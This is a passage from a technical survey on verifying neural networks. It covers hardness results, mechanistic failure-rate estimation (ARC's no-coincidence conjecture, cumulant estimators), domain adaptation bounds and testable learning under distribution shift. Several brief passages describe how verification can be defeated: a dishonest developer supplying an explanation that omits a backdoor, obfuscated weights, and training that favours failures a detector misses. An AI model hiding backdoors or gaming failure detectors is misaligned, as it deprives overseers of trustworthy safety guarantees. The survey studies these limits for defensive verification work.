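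Another reply is that even if no tool works for every network, one may still work for a particular network, because some networks are easy to verify. For example, if only 20 ReLUs can switch between active and inactive in the region of interest, checking at most 2²⁰ (about a million) linear cases covers every input in that region. Soltanalian lists a limit on such ReLUs, monotonicity, and a fixed number of inputs among the restrictions that might make efficient verification possible.

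Großmann answers that worst-case analysis is appropriate for general guarantees, since these must hold in rare and difficult cases. This is true of the inputs to a particular model, all of which a formal proof covers. But the hardness theorems are about the worst case over models, so they matter most when a dishonest developer chooses the model, as in spoofing. An honest developer could release only models that a tool can verify, although these might be less capable.

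Melo and colleagues take this approach further. They argue that developers could start from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned and combine them into larger systems that inherit the proof, rather than build a system first and then ask whether it is aligned. They also want a guarantee that the system always halts. Gumbau Mezquita replies that no algorithm can check all finite configurations. This addresses the system's finiteness, but not proofs that developers build up from its parts. A more serious difficulty is finding operations that remain safe when combined. Großmann similarly argues that individually aligned agents can still cause harm as a group.

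*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, also proposes designing systems so that they can be verified. As Großmann describes it, the approach combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier that produces quantitative guarantees. Developers would use only systems for which the verifier succeeds, so they would not need to decide whether an arbitrary system is safe.

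Großmann objects that the guarantee holds only if the specification and the world model are accurate enough, which he considers a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. This objection does not depend on computational complexity. The SoftSign example shows that the assumption can fail even on a small scale, since a property proved for exact arithmetic is false for the program that runs.

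## Estimating how often a model fails from its weights

For many purposes, a verifier needs only a reliable estimate of how often the model fails, not a proof about every input. Suppose the verifier can generate inputs from the right distribution and has a program, the failure detector, that recognises bad outputs. The failure rate is the share of inputs for which the detector flags the model's output. The verifier can estimate it by running the model and the detector on random inputs, without reading the weights. Reading the weights is worthwhile only if it provides something that sampling cannot, such as a guarantee with no chance of error or an estimate of a rate too low for sampling to detect.

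### Exact counts, fixed margins and tiny rates

The difficulty of estimating a failure rate depends on how precise the estimate must be. Suppose a network is built from a logical formula, as in the previous section, and counts as failing on any true-or-false input that satisfies every clause. Computing its exact failure rate then requires counting the formula's satisfying assignments, which is #P-complete.

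The circuit acceptance problem is to find a deterministic algorithm that estimates the share of inputs on which a given circuit outputs 1, to within a fixed margin such as 1/10. A randomised algorithm can easily make this estimate by running the circuit on a moderate number of random inputs, but nobody knows an efficient deterministic algorithm that works for every circuit.

An efficient solution would let us remove the randomness from every efficient randomised algorithm for a yes-or-no problem. Such an algorithm outputs 1 for at least 2/3 of its possible coin flips if the answer is yes, and for at most 1/3 if the answer is no. Once we fix the algorithm's input, we can treat it as a circuit whose inputs are the coin flips, and find the answer by estimating to within 1/10 how often the circuit outputs 1. Most complexity theorists expect that an efficient solution exists, but nobody has proved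 it. A verifier with a source of random numbers doesn't need one.

Distinguishing a tiny failure rate from zero is hard even with randomness. A formula with 100 variables and one satisfying assignment gives a failure rate of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A method that could distinguish such rates from zero for every formula could decide whether a formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard. Estimating the rate to within a factor of two is at least as hard, because such an estimate is zero only if the true rate is zero.

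Some failures have a structure that makes their rate easy to estimate. Suppose inputs are 100 random bits, and a model fails whenever the input contains any of 50 known triggers, each of which fixes 20 bits. Each trigger appears in about one input in a million. Adding the 50 rates gives about 48 in a million, but this counts an input more than once if it contains several triggers. To correct the sum, we repeatedly pick a trigger at random, generate a random input that contains it, and count the triggers in that input. The true rate is the sum multiplied by the average of 1/count. That average is at least 1/50, so 5,000 inputs give a typical error of at most 10% of the true rate, however rare the triggers are. But the verifier must already know the triggers, and finding them in a network's weights can be as hard as the general problem.

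### Proofs of accuracy for small Transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove accuracy guarantees by first working out how a network computes its answers. They trained 151 small Transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, few enough to test them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

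Each proof shows that a particular model's accuracy is at least some number b. It consists of a program that computes b from the weights and a mathematical argument that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

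| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check worst cases for pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on all of a set of simpler sequences. For 5, 17, 40, 23, the simpler sequences end in 23, have 40 as their maximum, and contain at most one other number from the original, such as 5, 5, 40, 23. Checking only the simpler sequences reduces the work by a factor of about four million. The guarantee drops by 4.6 percentage points because a sequence is counted as wrong if the model fails on any of its simpler versions, even when the model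 is right on the original.

The shorter proofs bound different parts of the computation separately, using the worst case for each, so that no step involves three numbers at once. Suppose one part adds 0 to the correct answer's score in case A and 10 in case B, while another adds 10 in case A and 0 in case B. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives only 0. Moving the second part's average in each case into the first part before taking minimums gives a bound of 10. This averaging step raises the guarantee in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

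Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs that used the same simplification of the attention head, guarantees were stronger for models that the simplification described more accurately.

For this task, sampling would give a narrower range with far less intellectual effort, as long as the verifier accepts a small chance that the range is wrong. The compact proofs also provide little information about rare failures, because the 95.3% accuracy guarantee allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, nearly 60 times the models' average of 0.08%.

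When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the individual errors were small, but the worst possible combination of them was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the resulting guarantee useless. They could rule out the worst combination only by multiplying the full matrices, which is the work the simplification was meant to avoid. This problem may become worse in larger networks.

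### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1, their sum could be as large as 10,000, but if they are independent, it is typically about 100. A proof has to allow for a sum of 10,000 unless someone can show that the errors largely cancel, whereas a heuristic argument uses 100 until someone finds a reason to think they don't. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed formalising such arguments in 2022, and the Alignment Research Center has since built a research programme on the idea.

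The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe rate is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separate rates takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if one trigger causes all three conditions, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A heuristic argument must therefore be open to revision when someone points out such a connection.

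The centre has no formal definition of a mechanistic estimate, but uses the term for one that comes from the structure of the computation and never assumes that unseen inputs resemble those already tested. Suppose a program has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, and the program outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate near 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2¹⁰⁰, because the tests establish only those 100 outputs. A higher estimate would require a structural reason for the program to output 1 on other inputs.

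### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

This approach assumes that such reasons exist. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by Eric Neyman, turns the assumption into a mathematical conjecture. It starts from Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

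- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit without special structure. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a reason for it that fits into a short string.

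Neyman first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. That property was too easy to verify, because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. Sampling doesn't work for property P when n is large, because the inputs that violate it are too rare to find that way.

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is co-NP-hard. Given any circuit D with n input bits, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its input unchanged if D outputs 1 on the first n bits, and otherwise flips the last n bits. The new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

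The weaker requirement means that V's acceptance does not prove property P. For instance, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. About 37% of such circuits would have P by chance. Because V must accept every circuit that has P, it would probably have to accept those that lack it too.

"This model never fails" resembles property P, since both rule out an outcome across an enormous number of inputs. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with property P has short evidence of it that an efficient program can use, even when no short proof exists. That would not show that anyone can find the evidence, or that the same holds for neural networks. If the conjecture is false, some circuits have the property without any such evidence. The Alignment Research Center writes that it might then lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense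 and change direction, unless the conjecture failed because of a flaw in its wording.

In the personal notes *refuting NCP*, awestover expects the no-coincidence principle to hold for many compressible systems but not in general. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argues that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. AISI's agenda lists proving the conjecture as an open problem.

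### Matching the accuracy of sampling

Since 2025 the centre has pursued a more practical goal: a mechanistic estimator that is at least as good as sampling. Its matching sampling principle states that every network architecture has such an estimator, which receives the weights, an explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε. The explanation may be no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. The estimator may take about as long as running the model on 1/ε² random inputs, and its squared error must be no larger than that of sampling.

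As stated, the explanation could contain the answer. The full version therefore requires the estimator to use one explanation to answer many questions about the same model, such as its average output in a randomly chosen context. The researchers expect that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, which they believe include trained ones.

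In another version of the principle, a second program monitors the training run and builds the explanation as the weights change, using about as much computation as training itself. The explanation would be a kind of digest of the training run, as in Neyman's question from the first section. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal view by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains that the program has to monitor training because a developer might obfuscate the finished weights.

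### Measured comparisons with sampling

In early experiments, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. One of their methods used the models' internals. Another, importance sampling, draws inputs likely to produce the rare output more often and gives each one less weight to compensate. According to *Low probability estimation*, an account of Hilton's work, the best sampling methods beat those that used internals, which beat ordinary sampling.

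The centre then studied a simpler problem, how to estimate the average output of a fully connected network with random, untrained weights on random Gaussian inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a description of the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network.

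The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. In a wide layer, each unit adds up many weakly related numbers, so its total is close to Gaussian and the low orders contain most of the information. For example, if that total has mean 0 and variance 1, the average output of a ReLU is about 0.40. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units per layer. For a fixed depth and a small enough error tolerance, the researchers prove that their fastest version beats sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments use ReLUs.

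In networks with 256 units per layer, the fastest versions used the same number of arithmetic operations as sampling and had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The advantage in running time may be smaller, because a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time in the current code.

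Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events by estimating how often one of the network's final values exceeded 3. With N samples and an event of probability p, the typical error of sampling is about √(p/N). This is larger than p whenever p is below 1/N, so a verifier would get a smaller error by guessing zero. The new method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, for which 1/N is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. For events 100 times rarer than that, its error was under 30% of the true probability, while the error from sampling would be about ten times the true probability. The method was more accurate than all the alternatives tested until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/N.

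Deep networks remain difficult. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The networks in the first phase had 32 layers. In a forum post, *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant judged that passing cumulants from layer to layer was no longer competitive at that depth.

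Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports matching the performance of sampling on several other random problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula and the permanent of a random matrix. This doesn't contradict the hardness results for the permanent, which concern exact values. Sampling also gives only approximate answers to these problems, and often poor ones.

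Progress on trained networks is much more limited. In 2025 the centre had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply to random weights, not partly trained ones.

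### Objections to these estimates

A heuristic estimate does not certify a model's failure rate. For networks with random weights, a guarantee on the estimate's average squared error limits how often the estimate is badly wrong. If that average is ε², the error exceeds 10ε for at most 1% of networks. But training selects a network's weights rather than drawing them at random, so this guarantee does not limit how likely the estimate is to be wrong for a trained network.

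The estimate may also miss structure that matters. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that an estimate that assumes independence can perform terribly if the assumption is false. It also says that the centre does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice.

The Alignment Research Center's main proposals do not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true, so a dishonest developer could supply one that leaves out a backdoor. A verifier who distrusts the developer could rerun training together with the program that builds the explanation, but would need enough computing power for both. The centre suggests that a version with checkable explanations might take longer by a factor equal to the size of the weights, and does not expect that to be practical.

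All these estimates, like sampling, depend on the failure detector. If a detector misses one failure in a thousand and the true failure rate is one in ten thousand, missed failures occur once in ten million inputs. Estimating the detector's alarm rate at 10⁻¹⁸ would not change that. Training a model to reduce the alarms could make this problem worse by favouring failures that the detector misses. For chest scans, even a perfect estimator would need a trusted source of correct labels.

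The remaining problem is how to describe the input distribution. Wu and colleagues use Gaussian inputs because a formula describes them completely, but no such formula exists for hospital scans or questions to a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning the distribution from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically, because the model, unlike nature, may have been shaped by training to look good. The centre has done little concrete work on this so far.

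## What can be said about error on a different distribution

A hospital about to install a classifier usually has plenty of its own scans but no reliable labels for them, so the labelled scans come from somewhere else. Learning theorists call the distribution of the labelled examples the source, S, and the distribution on which the model will run the target, T. The verifier can measure the model's error on S, has unlabelled inputs from T, and wants to bound the model's error on T.

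A common assumption is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct label of each input stays the same. This is plausible for chest scans, because an image that shows edema at NIH would also show edema at Stanford. But this assumption alone gives no bound on the error on the new distribution.

### Two labellings that fit the same data

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The source is the odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the target is the even numbers. In one world the even numbers are also labelled 0, and in another they are labelled 1. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, since each number has a single fixed label. The verifier's data are the same in both, as they were for the two targets in the first section that agreed on every training scan. For any model, the target errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, so no certificate of an error below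 50% can be valid in both.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses this kind of example to prove two theorems. For any learning algorithm and any number of source and target examples, there is a labelling for which, with probability at least 1/2, the algorithm's output has a target error of at least 50%. One theorem shows that this can happen even when no rule in the hypothesis class can reliably distinguish the two distributions. In the example, the share of the odd numbers in any interval differs from the share of the even numbers by at most 1/500, so rules with a single threshold cannot reliably distinguish source from target.

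The other theorem assumes instead that some rule in the class has low error on both distributions. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie above 0.99, where they alternate with source inputs as the even and odd numbers did. If the target labels are all 1, the rule "always 1" is right on the whole target and wrong on 2% of the source. If they are all 0, the rule "1 below 0.97, otherwise 0" is right on the whole target and wrong on 1% of the source. A good shared rule exists either way, but one cannot tell from the data which rule it is.

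People often correct for distribution shift by reweighting the source examples to resemble the target inputs. In this example, reweighting would keep only the source inputs above 0.99, which all have the label 1. A model that outputs 1 for every input above 0.99 would appear to make no errors, but it would be wrong on every target input if the target labels were 0.

If both assumptions hold, so that the distributions look alike and some rule does well on both, learning is possible. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a related result about the features that a model computes from its input. If such features help on some target outside the training data, there are infinitely many other targets on which they do worse than ignoring the input.

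### When the source covers the target

In these examples, the target inputs never occur in the source. Suppose instead that every input is at least half as likely under S as under T. With covariate shift, the target error is then at most twice the source error, so a model with 1% error on the source would have at most 2% on the target. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) states the corresponding bound for any such ratio.

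This certificate works only for models that are accurate on the source. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that without such a model, the same assumption helps very little. Suppose there are N possible inputs, all equally likely under S. Half are labelled 0 and half 1, in no discernible pattern. The target is one of these halves, so all its inputs share a label, and either "always 0" or "always 1" is perfect on it. Both models have a source error of 50%, so the factor of two bounds their target error only by 100%.

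One labelled target example would settle which model is right. Without it, the verifier needs to find a target input that also appears in the labelled source sample. As in the birthday paradox, this takes on the order of √N samples. The theorem states that no algorithm can reach error ε with probability 1 − δ on all problems of this kind if the source and target samples together number fewer than

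√((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N).

For inputs of 100 bits and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 870 trillion samples. The limit also applies to a verifier, because anyone who could estimate the two constant models' errors on the target distribution could choose the better one.

The difficulty remains even if we assume that similar inputs have the same label. Suppose inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with side length 1, and points with different labels are always at least 1/L apart. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives Ben-David and Urner's bound for this case, in which (L + 1)ᵈ replaces N. With L = 3 and 100 dimensions, the bound requires about 10³⁰ samples. Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which nearly all the samples could be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect, but the total must still be very large.

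### The discrepancy bound

The best-known positive result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every model h in a hypothesis class H,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ.

The distance d(S,T), called the HΔH-divergence, depends on how often models in H disagree with each other:

½d(S,T) = the largest value of |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

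The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H achieves. If a model's source error is 3%, ½d is 4% and λ is 2%, its target error is at most 9%.

The proof compares h with a reference model h*, the model that achieves λ. Nobody needs to find h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½d, and their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

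| Term | What the verifier needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| err_S(h) | labelled source examples | none beyond ordinary sampling |
| ½d(S,T) | unlabelled inputs from both distributions | computing it is usually intractable |
| λ | labelled target examples | the verifier does not have them |

One can estimate d by labelling every source input 0 and every target input 1, then searching for the classifier that best separates them among those that output 1 where two models in H disagree. Better separation means a larger distance. Finding the best classifier is intractable for most hypothesis classes, so researchers approximate it with ordinary training. But an incomplete search can only underestimate the distance, and with an underestimate the formula no longer guarantees an upper bound on the error.

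The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension of H. With a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the margin in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is about 7 percentage points for a VC dimension of 10 and 68 for a VC dimension of 1,000.

For large networks, d may be close to its maximum. If H contains both Zech and colleagues' network for telling NIH scans from Mount Sinai scans and a model that always gives the same answer, these two alone make ½d about 0.999. The bound is then vacuous even for a model that is equally accurate at both hospitals. A smaller class might be unable to tell the hospitals apart, but it might also contain no model that works well at both, which would make λ large.

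The example with odd and even numbers shows why unlabelled data cannot reveal λ. For threshold rules, ½d is at most 0.002 whichever label the even numbers have, but λ is 0 if that label is 0 and about 1 if it is 1. The survey calls such terms nonestimable and finds one in each of the main bounds of this type, including later versions that are tighter in some cases. A verifier with enough labelled target examples to estimate λ could use them to test the model directly.

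### Certificates for a shift of known size

A simpler bound needs no hypothesis class and no λ. Let P and Q be two distributions over labelled examples. Their total variation distance, TV(P,Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of examples. The examples that a model gets wrong are one such set, so

err_Q ≤ err_P + TV(P,Q).

A model with 2% error under P therefore has at most 7% error under any Q within a distance of 0.05. Improving this bound requires knowing more about the shift, because the shift might move 5% of the probability from examples the model gets right to examples it gets wrong.

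Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance instead. For distributions with probabilities p(z) and q(z), it is

H(P,Q) = √(½ Σ (√p(z) − √q(z))²),

where the sum runs over all labelled examples z. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no examples in common.

Their bound for classification error has a geometric interpretation. Represent each distribution by a vector whose entries are the square roots of its probabilities. Every such vector has length 1, and the angle θ between the vectors for P and Q satisfies cos θ = 1 − H². The model's error under P equals sin²α, where α is the angle between P's vector and the space of vectors that put no weight on wrong answers. Moving from P to Q can increase this angle by at most θ, so

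err_Q ≤ sin²(α + θ),

provided that α + θ is at most 90°. For an error of 2% and a Hellinger distance of 0.1, both angles are about 8.1° and the bound is 7.8%. Two distributions at that Hellinger distance can have a total variation distance of up to 0.141, so the simpler bound would give 16.1%.

The certificate requires only the model's error on P, or an estimate of it from a sample, and no access to the weights. It therefore takes hardly any more computation for a large network than for a small one. Earlier certificates relied on how smoothly a network responds to changes in its input, which is hard to compute for large networks. Weber and colleagues applied their certificate to EfficientNet-B7, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They describe the result as the first non-vacuous certificate of out-of-distribution performance at that scale. It covers every Q within a stated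 distance of the ImageNet distribution, but does not establish how far a new collection of photographs is from that distribution.

In a smaller experiment, Weber and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red in the training set, and reversed the colours in the test set. A classifier that uses only colour gets every training digit right and every test digit wrong. If 10% of the digits in a mixture have reversed colours, the mixture's Hellinger distance from the training distribution is 0.227. Apart from the margin for sampling, the certificate bounds the error on this mixture at 10%, which is exactly the colour classifier's error.

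Someone has to supply the size of the shift, though, which is straightforward if only the frequencies of the labels change. Suppose the share of scans with pneumonia rises from 1.2%, as at NIH, to 34.2%, as at Mount Sinai, and scans with the same label are otherwise alike. The Hellinger distance is then 0.36, and a model with 2% error at NIH has a bound of 37% on its error at Mount Sinai. The actual error can come close to that bound. A model that misses every case of pneumonia could still have 2% error at NIH, and its error at Mount Sinai would then be about 35%.

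Weber and colleagues consider estimating the distance from data largely an open problem for a general change in the inputs. A classifier that separates two samples shows that their distributions are at least a certain distance apart, but failing to find one does not show that they are close. The hospital classifier implies a Hellinger distance of at least 0.98 between NIH and Mount Sinai scans. For a model with 2% error, the bound on error under the new distribution reaches 100% at a distance of 0.93. The distance reflects every visible difference between the scans, including differences in image processing that may not affect the diagnosis. TDS learners do not need a stated distance because they test the new inputs and reject when the shift is too large.

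### Predicting error from unlabelled data

Other methods try to predict the error without a guarantee. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed one, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose a model errs on 10% of labelled source scans that it was not trained on. The method finds a threshold, say 0.7, such that the model's confidence is below it on 10% of those scans. If the model's confidence is below 0.7 on 18% of the new hospital's scans, the method predicts an error of 18%. Garg and colleagues found these predictions two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods across several kinds of shift in image data.

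They also proved that, without further assumptions, predicting every model's target error is as hard as identifying the correct labels. Suppose two labellings both fit the available data but differ on 30% of target inputs. A model that follows the first labelling has an error of 0% if that labelling is correct, and 30% if the second one is. The model's confidence scores are the same in both cases, so the method must predict the same error. The method's success on benchmarks therefore depends on confidence changing along with accuracy, and checking this would require labelled target examples.

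Agreement between models provides another estimate of error. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that two networks trained with different random choices disagree on new inputs from the training distribution about as often as each of them errs. For shifted data, *Accuracy on the Line* found that, across many models, target accuracy often follows a straight line when plotted against source accuracy on a suitable scale. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that where this holds, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. A verifier can fit the agreement line without target labels and use it to predict target accuracy.

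The pattern does not hold for every shift. *Accuracy on the Line* found only a weak relationship for tissue images from different hospitals. Like Amir and colleagues' method for ranking policies, the pattern cannot reveal mistakes that all the networks share.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) tried to obtain something closer to a guarantee, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the model under test on source inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The difference between the two disagreement rates is the disagreement discrepancy:

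Δ(h, h′) = Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)].

For the correct labelling f, the difference Δ(h, f) is exactly err_T(h) − err_S(h). So if Δ(h, h′) is at least Δ(h, f), the target error is at most err_S(h) + Δ(h, h′). For example, if the model errs on 5% of the source, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source and 20% of the target, the bound is 5% + (20% − 2%) = 23%, plus a margin for sampling.

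This bound is usually much tighter than the discrepancy bound because it fixes one of the two models instead of searching over all pairs. It also replaces the unknown λ with the assumption that the correct labelling is no worse for the model than the critic is. Rosenfeld and Garg report that this assumption held in nearly all of their experiments, but unlabelled data cannot confirm it. In the example of odd and even numbers, a critic limited to threshold rules could achieve a discrepancy of at most 0.002 against the model that always outputs 0, although the model's true error might rise from 0% to 100%. A critic that could recognise even numbers would account for that rise, but its bound would also be 100% in the harmless world.

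Agreement between language models is harder to interpret because developers often adapt several of them from the same pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ways of making such adapted models differ. Starting each one with a different random output layer reliably produced the straight-line pattern on image and language tasks, but changing the order or selection of the training examples did not.

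Models from different developers can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. At the 60% rate, two models that are both wrong on the same 10% of questions would give the same wrong answer on about 6% of all questions, and a verifier who counted only disagreements would miss those errors.

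## Learners that certify their own error under distribution shift

A learner that is allowed to refuse can guarantee its error on a new distribution without first computing how far that distribution is from the old one. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, developed this idea as TDS learning. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

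- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The difficulty is in being both sound and complete, because a learner can be sound by always rejecting or complete by always accepting.

The definition assumes nothing about the test inputs, but its basic version assumes that a single function from a known class labels every training and test input correctly. Under this assumption, the impossibility theorems of the previous section do not apply. In the example with odd numbers labelled 0 and even numbers unlabelled, if the correct labelling must be a threshold rule, with label 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 for the rest, then 1,000 is the only even number whose label is still in doubt.

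If the learner instead tested whether the two distributions are equal, it would need a number of samples exponential in the number of input variables, even in simple cases, and it would also reject harmless shifts.

### Thresholds on a line

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 above an unknown threshold and 0 below it. In the training data, the largest input with label 0 is 0.48 and the smallest input with label 1 is 0.52. Every threshold that fits the data lies between these two numbers, so the correct label of any input outside that interval is certain.

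If the learner outputs the threshold 0.50, its test error is at most the share of test inputs between 0.48 and 0.52. The learner can estimate this share from unlabelled test inputs. It accepts if the estimate plus a margin for sampling error is at most ε, and rejects otherwise.

If all test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, none fall in the interval, so the learner accepts. The test distribution may still be very different from the training distribution. If the training inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the total variation distance between the two is at least 0.9. If all test inputs lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the learner rejects because the training data don't determine their labels.

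The interval must also contain few training inputs for the learner to be complete, meaning that it accepts when there is no shift. With m evenly spread training examples, the interval's average width is about 2/m, or 4% for 50 examples and 0.2% for 1,000. A learner with enough training data is therefore complete.

### Why this is harder with many input variables

A halfspace, like a threshold gate, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its d input numbers reaches a threshold, and −1 otherwise. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which some of the remaining candidate rules disagree, and it corresponds to the interval on the line.

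The region where at least two candidate rules disagree can be much larger than the region where any particular two do. Suppose there are 100 independent standard Gaussian input variables, and the boundary is known to pass through the origin. If the training data fix the direction of the weights to within 0.01 radians, each candidate disagrees with the learner's rule on at most 0.3% of training inputs. But about 8% of inputs lie close enough to the boundary for at least one candidate to disagree. More training data shrinks this region, to 0.8% of inputs if the angle falls to 0.001 radians.

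More data does not help if the boundary may lie far from the origin. Suppose it is 10 units away in an unknown direction. Only about one Gaussian input in 10²³ lies beyond it, so a learner given a million training examples will almost certainly see only the label −1 and learn nothing about the direction. Any input at least 10 units from the origin might be on the positive side, and nearly half of all training inputs are that far out. A learner that relied on the disagreement region would reject even without a shift. Klivans and colleagues show that this method needs exponentially many samples for general halfspaces.

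### Comparing moments

In this example the learner could output −1 for every input. That is almost always right on the training distribution, but the test distribution might put many inputs beyond the hidden boundary. The learner can rule this out by comparing the moments of the two distributions, which are averages of products of input variables.

Let the unit vector v be the unknown direction, so that v·x is how far the input x lies in that direction. For Gaussian inputs, the average of (v·x)⁴ is 3 in every direction. If the same is true of the test inputs, at most 3/10⁴ = 0.03% of them can lie 10 or more units out in the direction v, because each of those adds at least 10⁴ to the sum being averaged.

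The learner doesn't need to know v to use this bound. Multiplying out (v·x)⁴ gives a weighted sum of products of four input variables. If the average of every such product matches its Gaussian value, the average of (v·x)⁴ is 3 for every direction v. With 100 variables, the learner has about 4.6 million products of up to four variables to check.

Klivans and colleagues' algorithm for general halfspaces combines both methods. If both labels appear in the training data, it locates the boundary precisely and checks the disagreement region. If only one label appears, it checks moments up to an order proportional to log(1/ε) and outputs that label for every input.

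### Sandwiching polynomials

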